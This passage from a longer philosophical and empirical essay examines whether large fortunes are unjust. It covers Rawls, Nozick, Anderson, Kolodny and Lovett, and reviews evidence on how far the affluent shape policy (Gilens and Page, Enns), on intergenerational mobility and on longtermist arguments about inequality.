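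The philosopher John Rawls proposed a stricter test, the difference principle, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It requires inequalities in income and wealth to benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. Suppose the imaginary country could choose among four sets of rules, and that sharing everything equally would discourage work and investment.

| Rules | Income of the 99% | Income of the 1% | Average |
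|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Light taxes | $50,000 | $5,000,000 | $99,500 |
| Heavier taxes | $60,000 | $1,500,000 | $74,400 |
| Very heavy taxes | $55,000 | $200,000 | $56,450 |

All the unequal arrangements are better for everyone than equal shares. But a bus driver living under light taxes can point out that heavier taxes would give her another $10,000. Telling her that she would have only $40,000 under equal shares doesn't answer her objection. The rich would lose $3.5 million each, but if they neither deserve that money nor have a natural right to it, they can't object that the change takes what was already theirs. The same reasoning doesn't support very heavy taxes, which would cost the bus driver $5,000. No other arrangement would give her more than heavier taxes, so the difference principle selects that one. Scanlon's own condition is weaker than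 Rawls's, but he expects the two to come close in practice.

This argument justifies some fortunes only by the incentives they provide, so the defence weakens if production comes to depend less on human effort. The argument also assumes that equal shares are the right starting point. Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own talents or position in it. They would have no reason to accept less than an equal share, or to refuse an inequality that leaves nobody worse off. Scanlon defends choosing principles of justice this way by arguing that members of a society cooperate to produce what they share, so nobody begins with a stronger claim than anyone else. He compares citizens to business partners who put in the same time and money and so would split the profit equally, but he concedes that the comparison is controversial because citizens don't all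 contribute the same amount.

Prioritarians favour the worst off, such as the bus driver, because their needs are more urgent. On Scanlon's reading of Rawls, the bus driver matters because she has an equal claim to a joint product, and those who take more than an equal share must show that this does not leave her worse off.

The Mises Wire review denies that equality is the starting point. It accepts that people could reasonably reject a society that left them worse off than they would be outside it, but says they can't reasonably demand more. All four sets of rules probably meet that standard, since few people would earn $40,000 alone in the wilderness. But millionaires would have almost nothing there either, so the comparison sets a minimum for everyone and leaves open how to divide nearly everything that people produce together. The review is right that Scanlon can't settle that division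 just by showing that arguments from desert and natural rights fail. As with Parfit's point about luck, showing that the rich have no special claim does not show that everyone has an equal one.

### Wilt Chamberlain's quarters

Robert Nozick rejected judging a distribution by how it benefits people. According to the entitlement theory in his *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), people are entitled to what they acquired without wronging anyone, or received from someone who was entitled to it and gave it freely. If someone has broken these rules, justice requires correcting the wrong. If nobody has broken them, the distribution is just, however unequal.

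Nozick's best-known argument starts from whatever distribution the reader thinks fair, including an equal one. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket. A million people come, and he ends the season with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Every fan was entitled to the quarter and chose to spend it this way, and people who stayed at home still have what they had before. Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust. On this view, people who are free to choose will upset an equal distribution, and anyone who wants to restore it must either forbid the payments or keep taking the money back.

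Scanlon agrees that nobody should forbid what Chamberlain and his fans do, since money would be little use if people couldn't spend it on basketball. But a tax doesn't forbid it. If Chamberlain pays half his extra income in tax, he keeps $125,000, the fans still see him play, and he can still decide whether to play for that amount. Constant interference would be a serious problem, but people who know the tax rate in advance can plan around it, as they already do.

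Nozick would say that the tax still takes what belongs to Chamberlain. This assumes that the fans were entitled to pass on a whole quarter untaxed. But the readers who chose the original distribution might have given everyone an equal income under rules that include a tax on large gains, and then the fans never had an untaxed quarter to give. The example therefore can't show that property rights are absolute unless we already think they are. Mises Wire is right, though, that this argument shows only that taxing Chamberlain is permissible. To show that justice requires the tax, Scanlon has to rely on his condition that inequalities benefit everyone.

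Nozick's theory also does not by itself justify existing fortunes, because it makes their justice depend on their history. Anyone who applied it consistently would have to ask how much of today's wealth goes back to theft, conquest or fraud. Scanlon notes that a complaint about such wrongs need not be about equality, since a man who is poor because a thief emptied his bank account objects to the theft. Scanlon also suspects that much of the recent growth of financial fortunes resulted from deregulation that financial interests had the influence to obtain. If he is right, a person could object to those fortunes without holding any view about how unequal a society should be.

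Nozick's claim that people who stayed at home are unaffected is also open to doubt. They have as many dollars as before, but they now live alongside someone who can outbid them for a house, hire their neighbours, or buy the local newspaper. They can object to this even if they find nothing wrong with how Chamberlain made his money.

### Standing below other people

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson accused her fellow egalitarians of forgetting this kind of complaint. She complained that they had devoted themselves to compensating people for bad luck, including the bad luck of a gloomy temperament, and neglected race, caste and class. She thinks that luck egalitarianism fails to show equal respect. In its pure form, it offers no help to people who could have bought insurance and didn't. Most luck egalitarians avoid this by forcing everyone to insure for their own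 good, which she regards as paternalism. People who do qualify for help get it on the ground that their talents or lives are worth less than other people's, which she calls contemptuous pity. Officials must also make intrusive judgments about how responsible each person is.

Anderson thinks the aim of equality is to end oppression, which people impose on one another, and to create a community whose members stand as equals. Her "democratic equality" guarantees all law-abiding citizens access to the social conditions of their freedom at all times, whatever mistakes they have made. People are responsible for getting other goods themselves, so some may end up much richer. Faced with the imaginary country, Anderson would first ask whether the rich can oppress anyone.

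Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) gives a more systematic account of what it is to stand below someone. Kolodny thinks people have a claim against being inferior to others in a social hierarchy, separate from their claims to a better life or to being left alone. As Wilson's (2024) review explains the argument, most people believe that a state has to justify its power, even if it treats everyone well. Kolodny thinks this is because the state puts some people above others. In a passage quoted in Sharp's *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (2023), he writes that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". He reaches this explanation by ruling out two others. The reason can't be that the state makes its subjects worse off, because an ideal state would not, and he denies that it is the use of force, because an ideal state would mostly use force in justified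 defence.

For Kolodny, a hierarchy consists of inequalities in power, authority or regard, where regard means favourable treatment such as courtesy and respect. Many of these inequalities are harmless because of what he calls tempering factors. They may be brief, easy to escape or limited to one area of life, or the people involved may be equals in some other recognised relationship. Icardi, in *Relations of Inferiority*, gives the example of a teacher, whose students are in one sense inferior but need have no complaint. A person can also be below someone who has no power over them. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, imagines a country where drivers often give lifts to white hitchhikers and never to black ones. No driver interferes with anyone's choices, yet white people have more power than black people because they can get strangers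 to help them.

### Is wealth a cause of low standing or a form of it?

Some relational objections to unequal wealth are instrumental, since they depend on wealth affecting people's standing. In Adam Smith's example, people who could not afford a linen shirt lost standing because others saw the lack of one as a disgrace. If people stopped judging one another by their clothes, this objection to unequal wealth would no longer apply, although low standing would be just as bad as before.

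One explanation of why low standing is bad is that it leads to further harm. *Why Be a Relational Egalitarian?* (2023) describes a company that rejects a female engineer and hires an equally qualified man because of sexist attitudes. If lost jobs and income were all that was wrong with sexism, living as equals would be valuable only as a way of giving people fairer shares of other things, and the relational ideal would add nothing to theories about fair shares. The paper concludes that the strongest reason to live as equals is that people owe it to one another. It concedes that the more obvious this duty seems, the less it tells anyone about particular policies.

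Kolodny also thinks the hierarchy itself is the wrong. Sharp asks what interest the claim not to be inferior protects. A claim to help rests on an interest in living well, but Kolodny names no comparable interest here, and Sharp admits to not knowing what the answer would look like. This gap hardly matters for slavery, because few people would think a slave with a kind owner had nothing to complain about. It matters more for milder hierarchies, where intuitions differ and it would help to know what the complaint is about.

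### Lovett's argument that money is power

The philosopher Adam Lovett argues in *Wealth, Power, and Equality* (2025) that unequal wealth is one of these hierarchies. In his view, it is a form of unequal standing as well as a cause of it.

1. People with more wealth can pay others to do what they want.
2. Being able to do this is a form of power over them.
3. Unequal power makes a relationship unequal, as it does between a king and his subjects, though less severely in the case of wealth.
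4. People have a claim not to stand in such a relationship unless they have waived it.
5. So unequal wealth wrongs people who have less and have not agreed to it.

It is hard to deny that wealth gives people power over others. Elon Musk, for example, could pay almost anyone to be his bodyguard for a day. Lovett thinks that countries can largely keep money out of politics by banning donations and restricting lobbying, but points out that no such law would stop the rich from hiring people. Labour laws limit what employers can demand, but a government could remove this power altogether only by forbidding people to exchange money for services, which would amount to confiscating the money.

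The next step depends on what power is. Some philosophers say it is the ability to affect what people do, and others say it is the ability to affect how well their lives go. A rich person has both abilities. Someone might reply that only the ability to make lives worse counts as power, and that paying people makes their lives better. Lovett answers with the case of a patient who will die without regular doses of a cure that only one doctor has made. The doctor will supply it if the patient becomes his servant. If the doctor refused, the patient would be no worse off than if the doctor had never existed, yet Lovett thinks the doctor plainly has subordinating power over him.

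Lovett defends the claim that unequal power is objectionable in itself by imagining a benevolent and competent dictator. Everyone is better off than under democracy, their rights may even be safer, and they all know that the dictator is in office for these reasons. Lovett thinks they are still subordinate. If so, an inequality can benefit everyone and still be unacceptable. The heavier taxes in the table might satisfy Rawls, but the 1% would still have 25 times as much as the 99%, and Lovett would object to the power this gives them.

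Lovett also denies that the trouble with kings and masters is only the contempt they show. A kidnapper still has power over hostages who despise him and tell him so. Unequal esteem is also not always wrong, since nobody has a complaint against Roger Federer for being more admired than they are. If one of two equally good artists becomes famous through luck, the other does not become her inferior. Lovett concludes that hierarchies consist of unequal power, and that contempt matters because people held in contempt are less able to influence others.

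He concludes that only completely equal wealth would remove the wrong, which is more demanding than anything in Rawls or Anderson. A guaranteed minimum would leave the rich able to hire everyone else. Heavy taxes on billionaires would not be enough either, because anyone with a little more money than a neighbour has a little more power. The wrong remains even if people are poor through their own fault, just as a people too lazy to resist a dictator early on are still subordinate once he is entrenched.

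Complete equality might leave everyone with less money, and Lovett accepts that there is some reason to reduce a billionaire's wealth even if nobody else gets any of it. He thinks this escapes the levelling-down objection, which concerns well-being. Clara's illness did nothing for Hugh, but destroying part of a fortune makes other people less subordinate, which is good for them. Scanlon defends objections to stigma and control in a similar way. Unlike Temkin, Lovett does not object to Parfit's Divided World, where neither half can have power over the other. But his reply faces a difficulty when a rich person has power over me because she can pay me. Destroying her fortune then also removes an offer that I might have wanted to accept. Lovett has to say that her loss of power is worth more to me than the offer, which is not obvious when the offer is a good job.

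### Is an offer really power?

The doctor's power comes from several unusual facts. The patient can't live without the cure, nobody else can supply it, and the doctor demands servitude in return. He would have much less power over the patient if ten rivals also sold the cure, and almost none if he were selling haircuts. The case shows that the ability to benefit someone can be subordinating, but not that it always is. One could instead take the narrower view that people have power over you when they can withhold something you can't reasonably do without. On this view, the rich have great power over a destitute worker but little over a household that can live comfortably on its own income.

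Another of Lovett's principles is that the more someone would lose by using power, the less of it he has. A strong neighbour has little power over you in a well-policed town, because he would go to jail for using it. Rich people can exert power by spending only a small share of their income. In the imaginary country, $1,000 is 2% of a year's income for an ordinary household and 0.02% for a rich one. But power also depends on what the other person would lose by refusing, and someone who turns down Musk's offer of a day's work still has everything he had before the offer.

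A rich person may also have enough money to change any one poorer person's life, but not enough to change everyone's. Lovett mentions Jeff Bezos's fortune of $150 billion, which would come to about $19 each if divided among eight billion people. Bezos could therefore change the lives of only a small fraction of them. Lovett says his complaint concerns each relationship between a rich person and a poorer one, not the rich and the poor as classes. But the more people there are, the less each has to fear or hope for from Bezos.

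Lovett agrees that people can waive their claim against unequal power, as patients do when they visit a doctor, if they do so voluntarily, have decent alternatives and can change their minds. Someone who becomes Bezos's assistant on those terms may have no complaint about his power as an employer. But most people have never waived their claim against his power, because nobody asked them whether he should have his fortune. Nozick might answer that customers agreed to it by buying from him, but each customer agreed only to a purchase, and some people never bought anything.

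Lovett's account of consent raises another problem. Bezos's assistant, who takes orders from him every day, may have no complaint, while a stranger who has never met him does. The stranger's complaint is that Bezos could offer them a job, yet if they freely accepted, their complaint about his power as an employer would disappear. It is strange that the mere possibility of an arrangement could wrong someone when the arrangement itself would not. Lovett compares consent to stepping into a boxing ring, after which you can't complain about being punched. This comparison doesn't explain the stranger's complaint, because someone who can only invite you into the ring can't hit you.

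One possible objection to Lovett's argument is that it proves too much, because it makes the owner of a slightly larger savings account an oppressor. Lovett can reply that the wrong is proportionate to the difference in power, so it is trivial in the case of the savings account and serious in the case of a billionaire. This is a reasonable reply, but it weakens his claim that complete equality is needed, since a society could remove most of the wrong by removing the largest fortunes. He also accepts that persuasion can subordinate people, and equal wealth would not remove that power. A rhetorician who could talk you into anything would have objectionable power over you, and ordinary charm and argument trouble Lovett less only because their power is usually small and often mutual.

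Nozick's complaint about patterns also has more force against Lovett than against Scanlon. Suppose two people have equal wealth and the same wage, and one saves $5,000 a year while the other spends it. After ten years their wealth differs by $50,000, which Lovett must regard as a small wrong. Officials would have to intervene continually to keep wealth equal, and they would themselves have power over everyone else. Lovett thinks that elections reduce such power, because representatives who misuse it lose their jobs. If elections can make political power acceptable, competition among employers, strong labour laws and a secure income might do the same for the power of money.

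### Control without inequality

In *The Many Evils of Inequality*, Schemmel doubts whether Scanlon's objection to control is egalitarian at all. The same doubt applies to Lovett's starting point. Suppose two partners own a small firm, and either could ruin the other at will. They are equal in wealth and power, but each may resent being at the other's mercy. Pettit would say that each dominates the other. Lovett and Kolodny, who object only to unequal power, would see no hierarchy between the partners.

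Scanlon separates two reasons for objecting to control. People want good options and the means to choose among them, and they also don't want to be under someone else's control. He thinks the second reason is more egalitarian because it concerns how people relate to one another. The partners' case suggests that it need not be egalitarian, since the complaint remains even though they are equals.

Kolodny argues that worries about domination are an unstable mixture of the wish to be safe from interference and the wish not to be anyone's inferior. Wilson reports Kolodny's further argument that nobody could satisfy a complaint against other people's mere capacity to interfere, because enough people acting together will always have that capacity. If Kolodny is right, only the part of Scanlon's objection about inferiority survives, and that part is egalitarian.

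The distinction affects what would satisfy a person who objects to a rich employer. Someone who wants only to be safe from the employer's control could be content with laws against arbitrary dismissal and enough income to quit, even if the employer remained a hundred times richer. On Kolodny's view, someone who objects to being the employer's inferior might accept this too, because a relationship that is limited and easy to leave may no longer be a hierarchy. Lovett would still object as long as the employer could afford to hire the worker and the worker could not afford to hire the employer.

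## Does inequality of wealth distort politics and close off opportunity?

Relational and process objections can be sound even if the rich never use their money to harm anyone. But an instrumental argument for smaller fortunes, such as that large ones corrupt politics or keep poor children out of good careers, needs evidence that this happens and that it would happen less if the fortunes were smaller.

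People often confuse the claim that the rich have more political influence than everyone else with the claim that they gain more influence as inequality grows. If the rich get their way because they vote more often and follow politics more closely, they would have extra influence in a mildly unequal country as well as in a very unequal one, and halving their fortunes might hardly change it.

### Whose preferences become policy?

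The best-known evidence comes from Gilens and Page (2014), *Testing Theories of American Politics*, which used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002. Each question asked whether people favoured or opposed a particular change in federal policy, and Gilens and his assistants checked whether it happened within four years. Gilens estimated support for each change among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, whom he calls affluent. He also recorded which side powerful interest groups took.

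When Gilens and Page examined them separately, support among middle-income people, support among the affluent and the stance of interest groups each predicted whether a policy change would happen. They then put all three into one statistical model to estimate the effect of each while holding the others constant. The coefficient for middle-income people fell from 0.64 to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the coefficient for the affluent fell only from 0.81 to 0.76.

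With the other groups held neutral, a policy change had an 18% chance of happening if one in five affluent people favoured it and a 45% chance if four in five did. The same shift among middle-income people made almost no difference, with the chance staying near 30%. The chance rose from 16% when five interest groups strongly opposed a change to 47% when five strongly favoured it.

The three factors together explain only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Most proposed changes fail, whoever wants them, and even those that 80% of the public favoured were adopted only 43% of the time.

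People at the 90th percentile are also not very rich, with a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Gilens and Page justify using them as a stand-in for the wealthy by citing a 2011 survey, in which the opinions of the top 2% of earners were much closer to those of the top 10% than to those of the average respondent. They infer that the truly wealthy have even more influence than their estimates suggest. This is plausible, but their data contain no direct evidence of it.

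### How often do the rich and the middle disagree?

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the same 1,779 questions in *When do the Rich Win?* Most affluent people and most middle-income people agreed on 1,594 of them (89.6%). On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times (53%) and middle-income people 87 times (47%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This count overstates the middle's influence, because Branham and colleagues treat a failed change as a win for whoever opposed it, and most changes fail anyway. A more revealing comparison is how often each group got a change that the other opposed. The government adopted 37% of the 107 changes that only the affluent wanted, and 26% of the 78 that only the middle wanted. The affluent had a real advantage, but a much smaller one than the headlines about oligarchy suggested.

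The affluent sometimes pushed policy to the left. Of the changes that passed over the middle's objections, 15 were conservative and 8 were liberal, including wider access to the abortion pill RU-486. But in 22 years, the middle never won a conservative change that the affluent opposed.

The political scientist Peter Enns explains why ordinary people might be well represented even if politicians ignore them. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), he argues that income groups tend to rank policies in the same order, even when their levels of support differ. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, a reply to Gilens, he gives the example of five redistributive policies that non-voters support more than voters do, by 8 to 14 percentage points. Both groups most favor raising the minimum wage, so a government that followed either group would be most likely to adopt that policy.

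Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replies that getting what you want is different from having influence. Middle-income voters who get what they want only because richer voters happen to want it too cannot get anything that richer voters oppose.

They disagree partly about what makes political capture objectionable. The 89.6% should reassure someone who objects to bad policies, such as tax laws written for millionaires, but not someone who objects to unequal influence. Lovett's benevolent dictator likewise subordinates people even when they are happy with his decisions.

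### Can statistics separate groups that usually agree?

When two groups mostly want the same things, it is hard to tell which of them the government is following. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that Gilens and Page's model could not distinguish between them. He generated artificial data in which middle-income people had substantial influence, and in over 20% of his datasets the model wrongly put that influence near zero. Gilens replied that Bashir had kept only about 5% of the datasets he generated, discarding the rest because they did not look enough like the real data. In the datasets he kept, the link between middle-income people's preferences and policy was unusually weak. When Gilens kept every dataset and removed another step that had shrunk middle-income people's influence, the error rate fell below 1%. Gilens's reply is convincing, but it doesn't settle a later dispute about his data.

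In his earlier work, Gilens dealt with agreement between income groups by studying only the proposed policy changes on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Among these, support from the poor (people at the 10th percentile) seemed to make no difference. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this method can hide a group's influence. The invented figures below show how.

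| Which group likes the change more | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 20% | 30% |
| The affluent | 40% | 36% |
| The poor | 60% | 27% |
| The poor | 80% | 33% |

An extra 20 points of support among the poor raises a change's chance of adoption by 6 points, whichever group likes the change more. But a straight line through all four rows is flat, because the changes that poor people like most start with a lower chance of adoption, which hides the effect of their support. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

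Enns tested the idea on 1,000 artificial datasets in which the support of the poor and of the affluent counted equally. Gilens's method gave coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 it had given in the real data. When Enns corrected for the paradox in the real data, he got nearly equal coefficients of 0.33 and 0.31.

This does not show that the poor and the affluent have equal influence. In another set of simulations, Enns gave all the influence to the affluent, and a corrected method still found that the poor had about as much influence as the affluent. He concludes that Gilens's data cannot show which income group policy follows.

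It is also debatable whether Enns's artificial country is equal. Policy changes that the affluent like more than the poor do are more likely to be adopted there, as they are in reality, and one could call this a political advantage. Enns doubts that it is one. In 1986, 17% of affluent people and 6% of poor people supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The proposal had a better chance because the affluent disliked it less, although most of them still opposed it. Enns suspects that organised interests, the very rich or politicians themselves may be causing the pattern.

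Enns objects to how Gilens and Page corrected for errors in measuring opinion in their 2014 paper. He finds that their results depend heavily on the size of the correction, which he thinks is too large. He does not raise Simpson's paradox against this paper, because Gilens and Page used all 1,779 questions in it. When he treats the public as a single group, its support matters at least as much as the stance of business groups.

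The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?*, asked Enns how much this changes. It still seems to Gelman that rich people rule, and he finds it hard to believe that influence doesn't rise steeply between the 90th percentile and the very top. Enns agrees about the very top, but says a study of the 90th percentile can't show it.

The evidence that American governments ignore the middle class is therefore weak. There is moderate evidence that the affluent get somewhat more of what they want. These surveys provide almost no direct evidence on the influence of the richest 1%, whose fortunes most critics object to.

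### Does more inequality mean more influence?

Elkjær and Klitgaard (2021), in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies of the United States and other democracies. In comparisons between rich and poor, policy followed the rich more closely about two-thirds of the time and the poor more closely 12% of the time. In comparisons between rich and middle-income people, policy followed the rich more closely about 60% of the time, usually by a moderate margin.

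The results depended heavily on how researchers built their models. Models that included several income groups at once had a 59% probability of producing the most extreme result, that policy moves with the wishes of the rich and against those of the poor. For models that took one group at a time, the probability was 8%. The bias toward the rich is fairly well established, but its size is not.

Elkjær and Klitgaard found a weaker bias toward the rich in the United States than elsewhere. If great inequality gave the rich more influence, the bias should be strongest there, because the United States is more unequal than other rich democracies and relies heavily on private campaign money. Studies of the Netherlands by Schakel and of Germany by Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer closely reproduce Gilens's American results. Enns names Schakel among the researchers who look only at disagreements, so the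 Dutch findings may share the weakness of Gilens's early work.

Policy may also follow the preferences of the affluent because they are better informed. Elkjær found that Danish policy did follow their preferences more closely, but apparently because affluent Danes express views closer to standard economic policy. If so, they may often ask for what the government was going to do anyway. Elkjær and Iversen compared 21 democracies and found that short-term changes in social spending followed the preferences of the rich, while its long-run level followed those of the middle class.

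None of this proves that inequality makes no difference, because countries differ in many other ways and ordinary surveys contain too few billionaires to study. Gilens (2012), in *Economic Inequality and Political Power (Part 3 of 3)*, warns of a vicious cycle in which the affluent win policies that make them richer and use the money to win more, but he doesn't test whether this happens. The case for reducing fortunes to protect democracy depends on the claim that the affluent gain influence as inequality rises, and the evidence for that claim is weak.

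### Do donations buy votes?

Gilens suspects that campaign money explains the greater influence of the affluent, because other explanations fit badly. Income predicts influence better than education does, so knowledge is not the reason. Poor and middle-income people say they care about political issues as much as the affluent do. Turnout also fits badly, because the main gap in voting is between the poor and everyone else, while the main gap in influence is between the affluent and everyone else. Donations are the form of participation most concentrated among the affluent.

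This is an argument by elimination, and direct tests have not given it much support. Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen, in *The Wealth-Power Nexus*, report that researchers have struggled to link donations to winning elections, or to legislators serving their donors. Strong candidates attract more money and also win more votes, so money can look more powerful than it is. In 1994, Steven Levitt addressed this problem by studying pairs of candidates who faced each other more than once, which holds the quality of the candidates roughly constant. He found that spending had very little effect on the result. In 2003, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder asked why there is so little money in American politics if it buys policy. Donations are tiny compared with the government spending they could influence.

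Bennett and colleagues add that politicians act as though donations were crucial to their success. Politicians may be wrong about this, or money may work in ways that don't show up in votes, for example by determining which proposals come up.

If money were the main cause, the bias towards the rich should be strongest on economic policy, which affects their wealth most directly, and on obscure technical questions that voters don't notice. But Elkjær and Klitgaard found no significant difference between policy areas, or between specific policies and broad measures. The evidence that campaign donations buy votes is therefore weak.

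The evidence for the influence of organised business is better, and it still holds after Enns's reanalysis. Gilens and Page found that business groups together had nearly twice the effect of mass-membership groups such as unions, mainly because about twice as many business groups took part in each dispute. Individually, a business group had about as much influence as a mass-membership group. Business groups' positions were slightly negatively correlated with what the average citizen wanted.

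But the political influence of businesses differs from that of rich individuals. Walmart, the world's largest company by revenue, has spent between $6 million and $8 million a year on lobbying. It opposed a higher minimum wage but supported food stamps, which bring its stores about $13 billion a year in sales. The Walton family owns almost half of Walmart. If a million small investors owned that share instead, the company would have the same reasons to lobby.

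### Two kinds of fair chance

Scanlon thinks that equality of opportunity consists of two requirements. One is procedural fairness, which means choosing people for desirable positions on the basis of relevant qualities. Which qualities are relevant depends on what the position is for. Hospitals employ surgeons to heal patients, so they should choose people for their skill at operating, not because they are related to the director. Favouritism and laziness can lead an institution to break this rule, and so can wealth, as when a university admits a weaker student because the student's parents paid for a library.

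Substantive opportunity means that anyone who would develop the relevant abilities with a proper education can get that education if they choose to, whatever their family's wealth. A country could select all its surgeons by a fair examination and still fail this requirement if only expensive schools prepared children for the examination.

Honest selection would restore procedural fairness without changing anyone's income, but substantive opportunity costs money. Scanlon points out that if most families can afford private schools, voters may refuse to pay for the public schools that the rest need. Economic inequality then damages opportunity through politics, even without corruption.

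It is harder to say how good the education of poorer children has to be. In the imaginary country, every child attends a decent school, but a rich family can still hire tutors for the surgeons' examination. If there are only 100 places for trainee surgeons, each tutored child who wins a place keeps another child out, so decent schools may not make the competition fair. Someone who holds the sufficiency view might reply that the losers still have good lives.

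### Are children less mobile in unequal countries?

Economists often measure mobility by how strongly parents' incomes predict their children's, usually with the intergenerational earnings elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.5, a family that earns four times as much as another can expect its children to earn twice as much as the other family's children. If it is 0.15, they can expect to earn only about 23% more.

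The economist Miles Corak compared these figures across rich countries. The elasticity is nearly 0.5 in the United States and about 0.15 in Denmark, which is also far more equal. Among the countries in between, mobility also tends to be lower where inequality is higher. Alan Krueger, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, named this pattern the Great Gatsby curve in 2012. Schmidt and Juijn also report that mobility is typically lower in unequal countries.

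The correlation is well established, but it is weak evidence that inequality reduces mobility. Few countries have good data, and those that do differ in schools, health care, labour markets and much else. Where employers pay a large premium for education, incomes will be more unequal, and educated parents will have more money to pass on their advantage. Good public schools could both raise mobility and reduce inequality. In either case, taking money from the rich would not necessarily help poor children move up.

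Part of the pattern may result from how the elasticity is calculated. The elasticity equals the correlation between parents' and children's incomes (in logarithms), multiplied by the spread of the children's incomes and divided by the spread of the parents'. If the correlation is 0.4 and the spread is the same in both generations, the elasticity is also 0.4. If the spread of the children's incomes then grows by 25%, the elasticity rises to 0.5, even if every child keeps the same income rank.

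Studying one country over time avoids some of these problems. Raj Chetty and colleagues reported in 2014 that the link between parents' and children's income ranks had hardly changed for Americans born between 1971 and 1993, a period in which inequality grew a great deal. This counts against the claim that inequality quickly makes it harder to move up. But when income gaps are wider, being born at the bottom puts a child at a greater disadvantage, even if the chance of moving up is the same.

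In *The Fading American Dream*, Chetty and colleagues (2017) measured whether children earn more than their parents did at about the same age, after inflation. About 90% of Americans born in 1940 did, but only 50% of those born in the 1980s. The economy had grown more slowly, and more of its growth had gone to people who were already rich. To separate these causes, the researchers simulated two alternative histories for the younger generation.

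| Scenario for children born around 1980 | Share who earn more than their parents |
|---|---|
| What happened | 50% |
| Faster growth, shared as unequally as in recent decades | 62% |
| Actual growth, shared as it was for children born in 1940 | 80% |

More equal growth would have reversed about 70% of the decline, and faster growth about 30%. When most of the gains go to a small group, few families benefit, however large the gains are. If the imaginary country's economy doubled and the top 1% took all the new income, 99% of children would earn no more than their parents.

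This is strong evidence about how the gains from growth were distributed. It does not show that governments could have shared growth more equally without slowing it, because the simulation assumes that total growth stays the same. It also doesn't measure opportunity in Scanlon's sense, since every child could earn more than their parents even in a country where only the children of surgeons become surgeons.

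### Inequality and the distant future

Schmidt and Juijn make an unusually ambitious instrumental argument against income inequality within rich countries. They argue that it lowers well-being now, will probably lower it over the coming centuries, and may make human extinction more likely.

The evidence is strongest for the present. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that doubling a household's income raises life satisfaction by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, whether the household is rich or poor. In the imaginary country, sharing all income equally would almost double the income of the 99%, to $99,500, while the income of the rich households would halve between five and six times. If the pattern held even for incomes that large, and if production didn't fall, 99 households would gain about 0.3 points each for every household that lost 1.7.

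Over centuries, the effect on economic growth matters more. Schmidt and Juijn find no consensus on this effect, since between 1994 and 2014 about as many studies linked inequality to faster growth as to slower growth. They give most weight to Federico Cingano's work on rich countries, which associates a Gini coefficient one point lower (on a scale of 100) with about 0.15 percentage points more growth a year. Cingano found that growth slows when the poorest 40% fall behind, but not when the very rich get richer. His result supports raising low incomes but is no reason to object to the fortunes at the top.

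The argument about the distant future starts from longtermism, the view that most of what matters morally lies in the far future, because so many people may live then. On this view, if inequality raised the risk of extinction even slightly, that would outweigh all its other effects. Schmidt and Juijn suggest that inequality adds to the risk by weakening trust and public institutions, letting elites capture governments, and dividing societies. Countries with these problems may be worse at preventing wars and engineered pandemics.

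Their evidence for the early steps is mixed. In some periods, the correlation between income inequality and polarisation in the US House of Representatives reaches 0.95, but they acknowledge that polarisation may cause inequality, or that something else may cause both. They say there is a growing consensus that inequality leads to elite capture, but the weaker bias in the United States is a reason for caution about that claim.

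The weakest step is the one from troubled institutions to extinction. The closest thing to a test is Matthew Kahn's finding that fewer people die in natural disasters in more equal countries, after allowing for national income, but surviving an earthquake is very different from preventing a nuclear war. Reducing inequality could also raise the risk of extinction. If equality speeds up growth, as Schmidt and Juijn think slightly more likely than not, it could bring dangerous technologies sooner. Wealthy donors also pay for much of the research on preventing extinction. Schmidt and Juijn reply that reducing income inequality would still leave enough large fortunes to fund this research, but that reply would not work for a plan to break up those fortunes.

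They call the argument speculative but think it still gives longtermists a reason to prefer equality, because more of the effects they can identify favor it. But the number of effects on each side is weak evidence when nobody knows how large each one is. The huge number of future people makes it very important whether inequality raises or lowers the risk of extinction, but doesn't help us find out which.

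## Can policy prevent the harms without changing who owns what?

A government that worries only about the effects of inequality can either reduce the inequality or leave it alone and prevent the effects. The insulation strategy applies the second approach to politics. It leaves inequality of wealth in place and uses regulation to stop the rich from buying political influence. If it works, the richest 1% in the imaginary country can keep their $5 million a year, and someone who objected only to political capture no longer has a reason to object to the distribution.

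### Keeping money in its place

The political philosopher Michael Walzer developed a well-known version of this idea in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). As Freiman (2012) explains in *Equal Political Liberties*, Walzer contrasts simple and complex equality. Under simple equality, everyone has the same amount of money, but money still buys almost anything, including political and educational advantages. Under complex equality, some people are richer than others, but their money doesn't give them power in other areas of life. Wilt Chamberlain can be richer than his fans, but it becomes a problem when he uses his fortune to lobby for a publicly funded arena instead of new schools. Walzer also feared that if governments enforced equal wealth, "state power itself will become the central object of competitive struggles".

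Rawls makes a more specific demand, that citizens have the "fair value" of their political liberties as well as an equal right to vote and stand for office. This means that their chances of influencing politics should be roughly equal whatever their income. He singles out political liberties because political power is positional, meaning that how much one person has depends on how much others have. For example, my vote counts for less if my neighbour has two. So while unequal incomes can benefit people with less money, unequal power can hardly ever benefit people with less power.

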